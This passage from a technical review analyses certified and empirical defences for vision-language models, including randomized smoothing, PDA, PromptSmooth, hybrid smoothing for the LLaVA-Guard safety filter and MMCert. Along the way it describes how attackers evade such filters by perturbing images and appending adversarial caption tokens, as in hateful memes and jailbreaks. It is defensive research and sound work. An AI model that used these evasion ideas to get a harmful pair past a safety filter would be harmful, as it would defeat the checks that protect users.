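On VQAv2, PDA recovers much of the accuracy lost under attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet-D, it also raises clean accuracy by 13 to 15 points, so part of the gain under attack probably comes from asking the question better rather than from undoing the attack. Combining PDA with random image augmentation worked best, reaching 80% on VQAv2 and 67% on ImageNet-D for the 7B model.

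The attack may have been fairly weak, however. Quadrupling its budget to 8/255 lowered the undefended model's accuracy on VQAv2 only from 45% to 39%, whereas the attack that Fu and colleagues used on the same model reduced its accuracy on TextVQA, a different benchmark, to zero at 4/255. An attack that corrupted more of the picture would presumably leave fewer details that the model could report correctly when asked the simple questions.

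Free-text answers are still hard to combine because they offer no fixed options to vote on. For captions, PDA instead uses a language model to check a caption's main claims against the VLM's answers and correct only the claims that those answers contradict. On the 7B model, the attack lowered the captions' similarity to the image descriptions from 0.858 to 0.753, and PDA raised it to 0.774, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

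Paraphrasing alone doesn't seem to help much. SemanticSmooth, an earlier defence that votes over ten paraphrases, left the 7B model at 45.2% on VQAv2 under attack, less than a point above no defence. A lighter version of PDA drops the simple questions but asks the VLM for a brief reason with each answer, which a language model then judges. It reached 65.2%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the extra evidence and how the language model weighs it.

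The defence therefore depends on the language model that combines the answers. Ovis2, another open VLM, answered 88.0% of attacked VQAv2 questions correctly with no defence. It scored between 89% and 90% with GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-Chat or Qwen2.5-14B combining the answers, but 61.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. The weaker model combined mostly correct answers into wrong ones and reduced accuracy far more than the attack did.

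Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of paraphrases from three to nine in two of the lighter versions, accuracy on ImageNet-D mostly rose or fell by a few points. They suggest that longer prompts and lower-quality paraphrases cancel out the benefit. Another likely reason is that all the questions concern the same attacked image, so the extra answers tend to repeat earlier mistakes.

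With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full version of PDA took 15.5 seconds per image and the fastest version took 5.5, compared with 4.5 without a defence. The fastest version is meant for multiple-choice questions and rewrites the options so that the correct one stays in the same position, for example by turning "jeans or T-shirt" into "lower body wear or upper body wear". The defender can then count the chosen positions without a judge to decide which answers mean the same.

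## What a certificate proves about an image

If the copies differ only by Gaussian noise and the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, a vote can also come with a certificate, of the kind Cohen and colleagues introduced, that the winning label stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the image. But the changes it covers are usually much smaller than those attackers make. For a VLM that writes text, the certificate applies only to the label that a judge model gives the answer.

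### Moving a cloud of noisy copies

Let A be the label that a classifier f most often gives to noisy copies of an image x, and let p_A be the probability that a copy gets that label. The noisy copies form a cloud around x with standard deviation σ in every direction. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image shifts the whole cloud by δ. If the length of δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled A cannot fall far below p_A.

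How far the probability of label A can fall between x and x + δ depends on where f gives other labels. Those labels lower it most at points that are rare in the cloud around x but common in the cloud around x + δ. How common a point is in one cloud relative to the other depends only on its position along the direction of δ. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side of x.

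Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. For a share p_A of it to lie on A's side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The attacker's shift uses up part of that distance, so

$$P\big(f(x+\delta+\eta)=A\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Label A keeps its majority as long as δ is shorter than the certified radius

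$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower A's share from 90% to as little as 61%, which is still a majority.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can behave randomly, as a VLM does when it samples its words. The formula can't be improved without knowing more about f, because a classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R. Actual networks may withstand larger changes.

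When there are more than two labels, the full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If A has 60% and the runner-up 10%, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. In practice, Cohen and colleagues treat all labels other than A as one, which is simpler but gives up the larger radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found on ImageNet that estimating the labels separately works better for large perturbations and the simpler method works better for small ones, and proposes an intermediate method.

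### From counted copies to a radius

The defender doesn't know p_A and has to estimate it by counting how many of n noisy copies get label A. The observed share may be too high by luck, so they use the Clopper-Pearson lower bound instead. If k of the n copies get label A, this is the value p̲ at which a count of k or more would have a probability of only α:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,\underline{p}^{\,i}(1-\underline{p})^{n-i}=\alpha$$

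The lower bound p̲ exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, which researchers usually set to 0.001. If all n copies agree, the sum has a single term and p̲ = α^(1/n).

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues is as follows:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common label.
2. Draw n new copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that label.
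3. Calculate the lower bound p̲.
4. If p̲ is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because a label that wins in one batch has probably been slightly lucky in that batch.

With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the procedure gives these radii:

| Share of copies with the label | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
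| 60% | abstains | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.60 | none |

In the last row, only the number of copies limits the radius. Even if f gave every possible image the same label, testing 10,000 copies could not rule out a different label for 0.07% of possible images. Using 100,000 copies would increase the radius only to 1.91.

Many of the defences above vote over ten copies, which gives practically no guarantee. At α = 0.001, fewer than ten copies cannot produce a certificate, and ten that all agree give a radius of only 0.0015. Changing a single colour value by one step out of 255 is a change of length 0.004, more than twice that radius.

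A certified radius describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so even a large radius doesn't guarantee the result of a small vote. In the example with p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce A's share to 61%. A vote over ten copies would then choose A only about 85% of the time, even if ties count for A.

A deployed system can abstain when the two leading labels are too close. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker could make the system usually abstain by using a perturbation slightly shorter than R to bring the vote close to a tie.

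The defender computes the certificate for the image they receive, which an attacker may already have changed. If the attacker changed it by less than the certified radius R, the original image would get the same label. If the attacker changed it by more, the received image can have the wrong label and still have a large certified radius, so a large radius is not evidence that an image is clean.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that are labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. With the best σ for each radius, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The same classifiers' ordinary accuracies were much higher, at 67%, 57% and 44% respectively.

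### Turning written answers into labels

Seferis and colleagues apply this theorem to text-writing VLMs by treating the model and its judge as a single classifier and holding the user's text fixed. Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, it covers this combination without further proof. It guarantees that the judge's most common label, such as "harmless", stays the same for every image within the radius.

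This works most naturally when the outputs are already labels, as with a fixed list of robot commands, where the judge only has to correct typing errors. It also suits medical questions with a definite answer. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) train Qwen models to give their reasoning and final answer separately, and use smoothing when the model answers. Accuracy under a projected gradient attack was 84.45%, compared with about 25% for ordinary fine-tuned models, but this is accuracy against one attack, not certified accuracy.

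Grouping free-text answers by meaning is harder to certify. The dictionary method forms its groups from the same copies it later counts, so no classifier f is fixed before sampling starts. A defender could avoid this by choosing a reference answer from the first batch, as in step 1 above, and then asking the judge whether each new answer means the same thing.

Seferis and colleagues also use the same copies to choose the winning label and to estimate its probability. This matters little with two labels, since it can at most double the probability of a false certificate, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The increase could be larger with many groups of answers.

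### How the radius grows with the number of copies

Since copies are expensive, the paper also derives how much radius a defender loses by using fewer of them. The uncertainty in an observed share shrinks with the square root of n. If p_A is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs, the average radius R_n with n copies is approximately

$$\frac{R_n}{R_\infty}\approx 1-1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where R_∞ is the average radius with unlimited copies and z_α is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. This gives 46% of the full radius with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. The approximation breaks down for very small n, and below about 30 copies it gives a negative radius.

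Seferis and colleagues tested the rule on LLaVA 1.6, using an image and harmful requests from the paper that introduced the VAE jailbreak. They set σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 and used up to 10,000 copies. The average radius with 100 copies was about half the radius with 10,000, as predicted, and about 60% of the radius with 1,000. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% compared with 10,000 copies. A defender can therefore get a rough certificate with fairly few copies, although even 1,000 copies took 38 seconds on four A100 processors.

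One of the four requests plotted separately in the paper could not be certified because LLaVA gave harmful answers to most of its noisy copies, and more copies would not have helped. The failure is still useful information, and a handful of copies is enough to predict it.

### What a radius of 1.60 covers

The paper's main text doesn't state the pixel scale for σ = 0.5, but it reports an average radius similar to those of image classifiers such as Cohen's, which suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the largest radius the test could certify is 1.60.

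A 336 × 336 colour image, the size that LLaVA's encoder takes, has 338,688 colour values. Changing each of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{338{,}688}\approx 18$$

This is more than eleven times the radius of 1.60. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1.60 evenly over the image can alter each colour value by only 0.7 steps out of 255, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who concentrates the change can't turn even one black pixel white, because that raises three colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.73.

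So the certificate covers neither typical norm-bounded attacks nor adversarial patches. Seferis and colleagues describe their result as a provable defence against recent jailbreak attacks, but the proof applies only to versions of those attacks that fit within the radius. Many of the experiments above suggest that smoothing may also work outside the radius, but they do not prove it.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, so the defender can increase σ and with it the radius. However, doubling an image's width and height also doubles the length of a perturbation with the same budget per colour value. Increasing σ in proportion would therefore leave the radius about as small relative to that length as before.

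The task probably made LLaVA's certificates easier to obtain. The harmful request is in the text and is unrelated to the picture, so the model can refuse without recognising anything in the picture. At σ = 0.5, five times SmoothGuard's default, the noise may hide much of the picture. A model that ignored images and always refused would have the largest possible radius, but it would be useless for answering questions about photographs.

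A certified "harmless" label doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. An attacker can change a correct description to a wrong one or a refusal without violating the certificate. To protect the content of an answer, the defender has to certify a label for that content, such as the name of the object or the option selected in a multiple-choice question.

### A judge that errs in one direction

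The judge also makes mistakes, so the share of answers that it calls harmless, q, may differ from the true share, p. Seferis and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the judge has the same error rate ε for harmful and harmless answers. The judge then correctly passes a share 1 − ε of the harmless answers and wrongly passes a share ε of the harmful ones:

$$q=p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

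For example, if q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, then p is about 0.83. Equal error rates pull the judge's count towards one half, so when q is above one half, the true majority is larger than it appears. This leads to their second theorem, that a defender who knows only that ε is below one half can safely use q in place of p.

Using q is safer than correcting it with a guessed ε. The corrected value rises with ε, so a defender who uses an upper limit for the error rate overestimates p. If the judge in the example makes no mistakes on these answers, the true share is 0.80, not the corrected 0.83.

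The larger problem is that the error rates may not be equal. Suppose that 45% of the answers are harmless and the judge recognises all of them, but also passes 20% of the harmful ones. It then reports

$$0.45+0.55\times 0.20=0.56$$

or 56% harmless, although most answers are harmful. The judge's overall error rate is only 11%, well below one half. With 100 copies, the procedure would normally abstain, but with 10,000 it would typically certify "harmless" with a radius of about 0.06. The result is statistically sound for the judge's label and wrong about the answers, and extra copies only make the false certificate more likely.

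A defender can guard against this if they know an upper limit a for the share of harmful answers that the judge passes. In the worst case, the judge never rejects a harmless answer, and then

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{q-a}{1-a}$$

With a = 0.20, the example gives p ≥ 0.45, so the procedure rightly abstains. When the vote is clear, the correction reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.57 if all 10,000 copies pass. The value of a is hard to find because it has to hold for this particular request, and the judge may repeat the same mistake on nearly every answer to it.

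### Certificates for CLIP when the labels change

CLIP needs no judge, but the original model wasn't trained on very noisy images, so its p_A is often low. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), smoothing raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 24.7% for perturbations of length 0.5, but CLIP remained vulnerable at length 1.0.

CLIP's users can also write new labels at any time, and each new list creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, reuse earlier certificates for the same image. Their incremental method looks for an earlier wording of the labels, such as "a photo of a dog" instead of "a picture of a dog", that gives nearly the same results on 10,000 noisy copies. If the two wordings disagree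 on at most a share ζ of all possible copies, the new radius is at least

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}-\zeta)$$

where p̲ is the lower bound from the earlier certificate. With σ = 0.25, p̲ = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.31. The defender has to estimate ζ from the copies too, with an upper confidence bound.

Wordings with very similar text embeddings differed widely in p_A, so Nirala and colleagues had to search for a match separately for each image. At σ = 0.25, they found a match with less than 1% disagreement for only about 30% of ImageNet images. With one version of CLIP, the method was 1.32 times as fast as starting again, but at σ = 1.00 it was slightly slower.

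Storing the embeddings works much better. Changing the labels doesn't change the embeddings of the noisy images, so the defender can compute them once and compare them with any new labels. This gives exactly the same certificates about 46 times as fast, but takes about 205 MB of storage for each image. Replacing the stored embeddings with a fitted Gaussian distribution reduces the storage to 8.4 MB and increases the speed-up to about 137 times. However, the fitted version sometimes overestimates the radius, and the proposed remedy of lowering p̲ by 1% has experimental support but no proof. None of these methods speeds up the first certificate for a new image.

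Nirala and colleagues also measure their radii on a different scale, because they add the noise after CLIP has resized the image and normalised its colours. Normalising divides each value by about 0.27, which makes a change to the original pixels almost four times as large. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 adds a further factor of up to about seven. A radius of 0.5 after both steps may therefore correspond to only about 0.02 in the original pixels. When Nirala and colleagues made a comparison in the original pixel space, they found very limited certified robustness.

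### Certifying the embedding instead of the answer

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any perturbation of length at most r, the smoothed embedding of the attacked image has a similarity to the clean embedding of at least

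$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than r/σ. S takes the place of p_A in Cohen's argument. If c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75 for a perturbation of length 0.25 and 0.48 for one of length 0.5.

Whether this is enough to protect a label depends on how close the competing labels are. Xia and colleagues added a small denoising network before CLIP and another network that refines its embeddings, then trained a classifier for 50 ImageNet classes. At σ = 0.5, its clean accuracy was 95.9%. Its certified accuracy was 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at 1.0, close to the 73.3% and 53.0% from ordinary smoothing with the same additions.

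Matching photographs to captions was much harder. At σ = 0.25, CLIP chose the right MS-COCO caption for 56.1% of clean images, but certified accuracy was 19.6% at a radius of 0.125 and 9.3% at 0.5. Many captions describe similar scenes, so a small change in the embedding can make a different caption the closest match. Certifying open-ended image descriptions is likely to be hard for the same reason.

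For LLaVA, Xia and colleagues certify only the image encoder, because there is no simple threshold for how far an embedding can move before the written answer changes. They also tested actual attacks with a budget of 16/255. Averaging eight copies at σ = 0.25 and using the two added networks raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's captions under M-Attack from 1% to 63%. These perturbations can have a length of about 37, while the average certified radius for CLIP at the same noise level was 0.27, so the improvement is experimental, not certified. Jain and colleagues likewise conclude that certifying a text-writing VLM from image to answer remains difficult. None of these guarantees cover changes to the user's text, which need a different method, such as the one in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026).

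### PromptSmooth for medical images

Medical models of the CLIP type also lose accuracy on noisy images, and retraining them takes large amounts of data that hospitals may be unable to share. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and replaces the words around each label, such as "an image patch of", with trainable embeddings. The full method combines a few-shot version, which learns these embeddings from 16 examples per class with added noise, and a zero-shot version, which adjusts them for each test image. The zero-shot version needs no correct label and uses 100 noisy copies of the image to make the model's predictions confident and consistent.

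The table gives results for PLIP, a model for microscope images of tissue, on a dataset with nine tissue types. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each certificate uses 10,000 copies with α = 0.001. Each cell shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, at the noise level that worked best for that radius:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP with ordinary text | 38.2% (56.6%) | 20.8% (28.9%) | 11.0% (11.0%) |
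| Diffusion model as denoiser | 49.0% (53.0%) | 41.0% (53.0%) | 26.0% (53.0%) |
| PromptSmooth, few-shot | 67.6% (81.2%) | 52.2% (75.6%) | 26.4% (50.4%) |
| PromptSmooth, zero-shot | 49.0% (57.6%) | 29.0% (30.2%) | 28.6% (30.2%) |
| PromptSmooth, both | 81.0% (82.0%) | 74.8% (76.6%) | 48.4% (54.0%) |

The 11.0% in the first row is about what random guessing among nine equally common types would give. Clean and certified accuracy are both 11.0%, and certified accuracy stays there up to a radius of 1.5, so the model is probably giving every image the same label. Such a label would be stable but useless for diagnosis. MedCLIP, a model for X-rays, came close to this on a pneumonia dataset with three classes, where the full method gave 34.6% clean accuracy and 33.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

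The full method has very small gaps between clean and certified accuracy, perhaps partly because it adapts to each test image. Cohen's theorem requires the same classifier for the original and the attacked image. If the text embeddings depend on the image, an attacker who changes the image also changes the classifier. The certificate still holds if the embeddings learned from the original image are kept fixed, but not for the complete procedure, which would learn new ones from the attacked image. The adaptation also optimises for agreement between noisy copies, which increases p_A whether or not the label is correct.

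The few-shot version doesn't have this problem, because its embeddings are fixed before the test image arrives. Its 52.2% at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 75.6%, is therefore more reliable, and still higher than the 41.0% with a diffusion model.

In *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) introduce PromptSmooth++, which extends the method to the image side because adjusting the text alone worked poorly at high noise levels. The few-shot version learns additional inputs for both the image and text encoders, while the zero-shot version uses LoRA to adjust the image encoder for each test image. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods across several medical models and kinds of image. However, the zero-shot version again lets the test image change the classifier,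 so the same objection applies to its certificates.

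## Certificates when image and text both change

The caption "Look how many people love you" is friendly, and a photograph of an empty desert is harmless, but together they make an insult. A safety filter that checks the picture and the caption separately will miss it. A filter that checks them together can catch it, but an attacker may then alter both, adding faint noise to the photograph and a few odd tokens to the caption until the filter no longer flags the pair. The image certificates described so far don't cover this attack because they assume that the user's text stays fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) introduces hybrid smoothing, which certifies a filter's decision against changes to both inputs.

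### Why two certificates do not add up

A certificate for the image or the text holds only while the other input stays fixed. An attacker who changes both may therefore succeed even if both certificates are correct.

Suppose a filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of an image with a one-word caption. The image noise has σ = 1. The text noise leaves the word "love" in 80% of the copies and turns it into "like" in the other 20%, and an attacker who swaps the word reverses these shares. The attacker can also change the image by a length of 1. The filter is then certain to flag at least the following share of copies:

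| What the attacker changes | Guaranteed share of flagged copies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| The image | 61% |
| The word | 60% |
| Both | 32% |

A majority vote survives either change alone, but nothing guarantees that it survives both.

The last row follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how common a noisy copy is after the attack compared with before. Copies with "love" have a text ratio of 0.25, and copies with "like" have a text ratio of 4. The image also has a ratio, and because the text and image noise are independent, the ratio for the whole copy is the product of the two. The worst possible filter flags the copies with the lowest products, since these become rare after the attack, and passes the rest. A low text ratio can offset a high image ratio, so separate thresholds for text and images can't describe this filter.

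The paper proves the same point with a counterexample in which the text has two possible values, with ratios of 1 and a large number M. These exact ratios are impossible, because if one of the two values is equally common before and after the attack, the other must be too. Multiplying both ratios by a suitable constant fixes the example without affecting the argument.

A defender who adds noise to both inputs can still get a valid joint guarantee by applying the two bounds in turn. In the example, changing the word lowers the guaranteed share to 60%, and changing the image then lowers it to 23% by Cohen's formula. The joint calculation gives 32%, which is the best possible bound if the defender knows only that the original share was 90%. The paper doesn't compare its certificate with this simpler one, so it is unclear how much the joint calculation improves the guarantee on real inputs.

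### One threshold for both inputs

Hybrid smoothing certifies a filter that labels each input "Safe" or "Unsafe". It works as follows:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the input. In each, add Gaussian noise to the image and replace each eligible text token, with probability β, by a random other token from the vocabulary.
2. Run the filter on every copy and calculate a lower confidence bound p_A on the share it flags as unsafe.
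3. Choose a text budget d, the number of tokens the attacker may change, and an image budget ε, the length of the change to the image.
4. Find the likelihood-ratio threshold t* at which the copies below it make up a share p_A of all copies of the original input.
5. Calculate how large a share those same copies would make up after the attack. If this share V is above a decision threshold τ for the worst text within the budget, the "Unsafe" label is certified.

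Let P(z) be the probability of a noisy text z before the attack, P′(z) its probability afterwards, and γ(z) = P′(z)/P(z). Step 4 solves

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\log\frac{t^*}{\gamma(z)}\right)=p_A$$

and step 5 evaluates

$$V=\sum_z P'(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\log\frac{t^*}{\gamma(z)}-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

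If the text doesn't change, every γ(z) is 1 and V reduces to Cohen's formula.

With text noise alone, step 4 is awkward because many noisy texts have exactly the same ratio, and the right cut-off may fall in the middle of a tie. The image noise varies continuously and breaks these ties, so there is always exactly one t*. The defender also doesn't have to search for the worst text, because with random replacement, any two attacks that change the same number of tokens give the same set of ratios.

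The text budget is expensive. If the attacker changes d tokens, a noisy copy gives no clue to which version it came from only when the noise has replaced all d of them, and this happens with probability β^d. The filter might behave well only on the other copies, which almost never occur after the attack. A certificate therefore needs p_A to be above roughly 1 − β^d, and it can guarantee a share of at most about β^d afterwards. For β = 0.25, the paper's default, this gives:

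| Changed tokens d | p_A must exceed | Guaranteed share after the attack, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These limits are exact if the noise masks tokens instead of replacing them. The paper prefers random replacement because its certificates are stronger in theory, but the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of noise for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and found the same certified text budget in 11 of 12 cases.

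### Hateful memes with LLaVA-Guard

The main experiment uses LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that reads an image, a text and a written safety policy and replies "Safe" or "Unsafe". The policy is fixed, and the attacker cannot change it. The test cases come from Hateful Memes, a dataset of captioned pictures. The researchers discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged even without the picture, erased the writing from the pictures with an image editor, and checked that each cleaned picture was safe alone. They then kept the 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard flagged as unsafe.

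The attacker may append up to d tokens to the caption and change the image by a distance of up to ε. The comparison covers the 100 of 400 cases where text-only or hybrid smoothing could certify something. On these, hybrid smoothing had a mean certified image radius of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. Its mean text budget was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing the text alone.

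The two hybrid averages cannot be combined into one guarantee. The radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds a single token, while 3.07 is the average of the largest text budget for each input. With three added tokens and an image budget of 0.5, hybrid smoothing certified 38% of cases at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing, even when the change to the image was tiny. This is because, as the table above shows, the filter could miss at most two of 10,000 copies and still qualify at d = 5.

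Selecting the 100 cases also raises the averages. If the other 300 had no certified text budget, the mean over all 400 would be about 0.8 tokens. On MM-SafetyBench, only 7.5% of 1,680 samples had an image and text that were safe separately but unsafe together. The mean certified budgets there were 3.62 tokens for text and a radius of 3.37 for images, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the memes.

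Increasing β allows longer suffixes but certifies fewer inputs. At β = 0.1, the method certified 82% of inputs with a mean text budget of 2.29 tokens. At β = 1.0, it certified 41% with a mean of 8.00. The exact percentages match 14 and 7 out of 17 inputs, so this comparison probably rests on a very small sample. With β = 1.0, the noise replaces every appended token, so no suffix can affect the filter's decision. This isn't always desirable because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a short suffix such as "Do not answer this" can make a harmful request harmless.

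A deployed filter receives one string, with no marker showing where the attacker's suffix begins. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the first ten tokens fixed and add noise to everything after them. The hybrid experiment adds noise only to the suffix, which preserves the caption but assumes that the defender knows where the caption ends. When the attacker could instead replace tokens anywhere in the text, the mean certified budget was 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Changing one word, such as "love" to "hate", can change the meaning of the whole meme.

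### A decision threshold of 0.0046%

All these results use τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the filter's decision stays "Unsafe" as long as it flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. The slides for *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* explain smoothing as a majority vote with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but the experiments follow a very different rule. When only the image changes, the radius is

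$$r=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

Since Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.9, the low threshold adds 3.9σ to the radius that a majority vote would give. The following table shows the effect for σ = 1 and β = 0.25, calculated from the formulas above:

| p_A | Majority vote, image only | Low threshold, image only | Low threshold, one token added | Low threshold, three tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
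| 10% | none | 2.6 | none | none |
| 50% | 0 | 3.9 | none | none |
| 90% | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | none |
| 99% | 2.3 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

At σ = 1.0, an input that the filter flags in half of its randomised copies gets a radius of about 3.9 under the low threshold and zero under a majority vote. An input flagged in only a tenth of its copies still gets 2.6 under the low threshold. The paper doesn't state σ for its average radii, but they presumably come from σ = 1.0, because at σ = 0.5 even an input that the filter always flags could only reach about 3.6. The mean image-only radius of 3.99 therefore isn't evidence that the filter flagged most copies of a typical input.

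A majority vote would eliminate the text certificates, because at β = 0.25 one added token lowers the guaranteed share to 25% or less. For their text filters, Chen and colleagues found that raising τ to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the mean certified text budget to zero in the six configurations they examined. This differs from the paper's prediction that its results would be "qualitatively stable" if τ changed.

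Such a low threshold causes false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand noisy copies of a harmless holiday photograph and its caption, a majority vote would almost never block the input, but the low threshold would, because 0.1% is about 22 times τ. The text noise alone may cause such wrong flags, since it draws tokens from the whole vocabulary, including slurs and violent words.

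A defender also needs many copies to establish that an input is safe. If the filter flags none of 10,000 copies, the true share it would flag could still be as high as 0.046% at 99% confidence, ten times the threshold τ. Chen and colleagues chose τ by drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless text prompt in a set. When their filters flagged none of a prompt's copies, the upper confidence bound on its false-alarm probability was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They caution that this doesn't establish a general false-alarm rate of zero, partly because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold.

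*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* reuses this number for a different filter that also reads noisy images. It calls the threshold conservative, which is fair in the sense that the filter blocks an input on even the slightest evidence that it is unsafe. The paper reports checking that image noise alone does not make the filter answer "Unsafe", but it gives no false-alarm rate on safe inputs. A service would need that rate to judge whether the filter blocks too many ordinary pictures to be usable.

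### What the attack test can detect

The paper also attacks its own defence. The attack alternates between improving a text suffix and improving the image, and aims to make the filter label as many noisy copies as possible "Safe". It ran for 20 rounds on 20 examples, with 1,000 copies to estimate each result:

| Attack budget | Safe% |
|---|---|
| Certified text and image budgets | 74.3% |
| Image budget increased to 1.5 times | 75.3% |
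| Image budget increased to 3 times | 76.6% |
| Text budget increased by 2 tokens | 76.4% |
| Text budget increased by 4 tokens | 90.2% |

Safe% is probably the average share of noisy copies that the filter labels "Safe". The paper defines it as the share of trials in which the probability of a "Safe" label exceeds the decision threshold, but this can't be right. The filter's decision changes when that probability exceeds 1 − τ, or 99.995%, so the first row would mean that attacks within the certified budgets succeeded 74% of the time, which the theorem rules out. The paper's discussion also compares Safe% itself with 99.995%, which fits an average share better than a share of trials.

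On this reading, the filter still flags about 26% of the copies after the attack. Any input with a certified text budget of at least one token must have had more than 75% of its copies flagged beforehand, so the attack was quite effective. The defence holds in this test because its threshold τ is so low that 26% is still far above it. A majority vote would probably have let most of these inputs through.

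The test could hardly have detected a violation, because even if the filter labelled all 1,000 copies "Safe", the true share of flagged copies could be as high as 0.46%, a hundred times τ. Support for the certificate therefore comes from its proof. Tripling the image budget barely changed the result, which suggests that either the attack made little use of the image or the certified radius is much smaller than the change the filter can tolerate.

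### Subsampling both inputs with MMCert

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models that take several inputs. It randomly keeps a few elements of each input, such as pixels or audio frames, removes the rest and takes a majority vote over many such samples. The attacker may change only a limited number of elements in each input, but can change them completely.

A sample that contains none of the changed elements is the same before and after the attack. If input i has n_i elements, of which the defender keeps k_i and the attacker changes r_i, the probability of such a sample is

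$$Q=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

Apart from rounding, the winning label is certified if its share exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − Q).

In one experiment, a model recognises emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and MMCert keeps 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each, Q is about 0.61, so the winning label needs a lead of 78 percentage points. MMCert certified a correct answer for more than 40% of the test cases. Randomized ablation, an earlier method that samples from all the frames in one pool, certified none. MMCert can set how much to keep of each input separately. In a second experiment, on finding the road in camera and depth images, results improved when MMCert kept fewer elements of the input that the attacker could change more.

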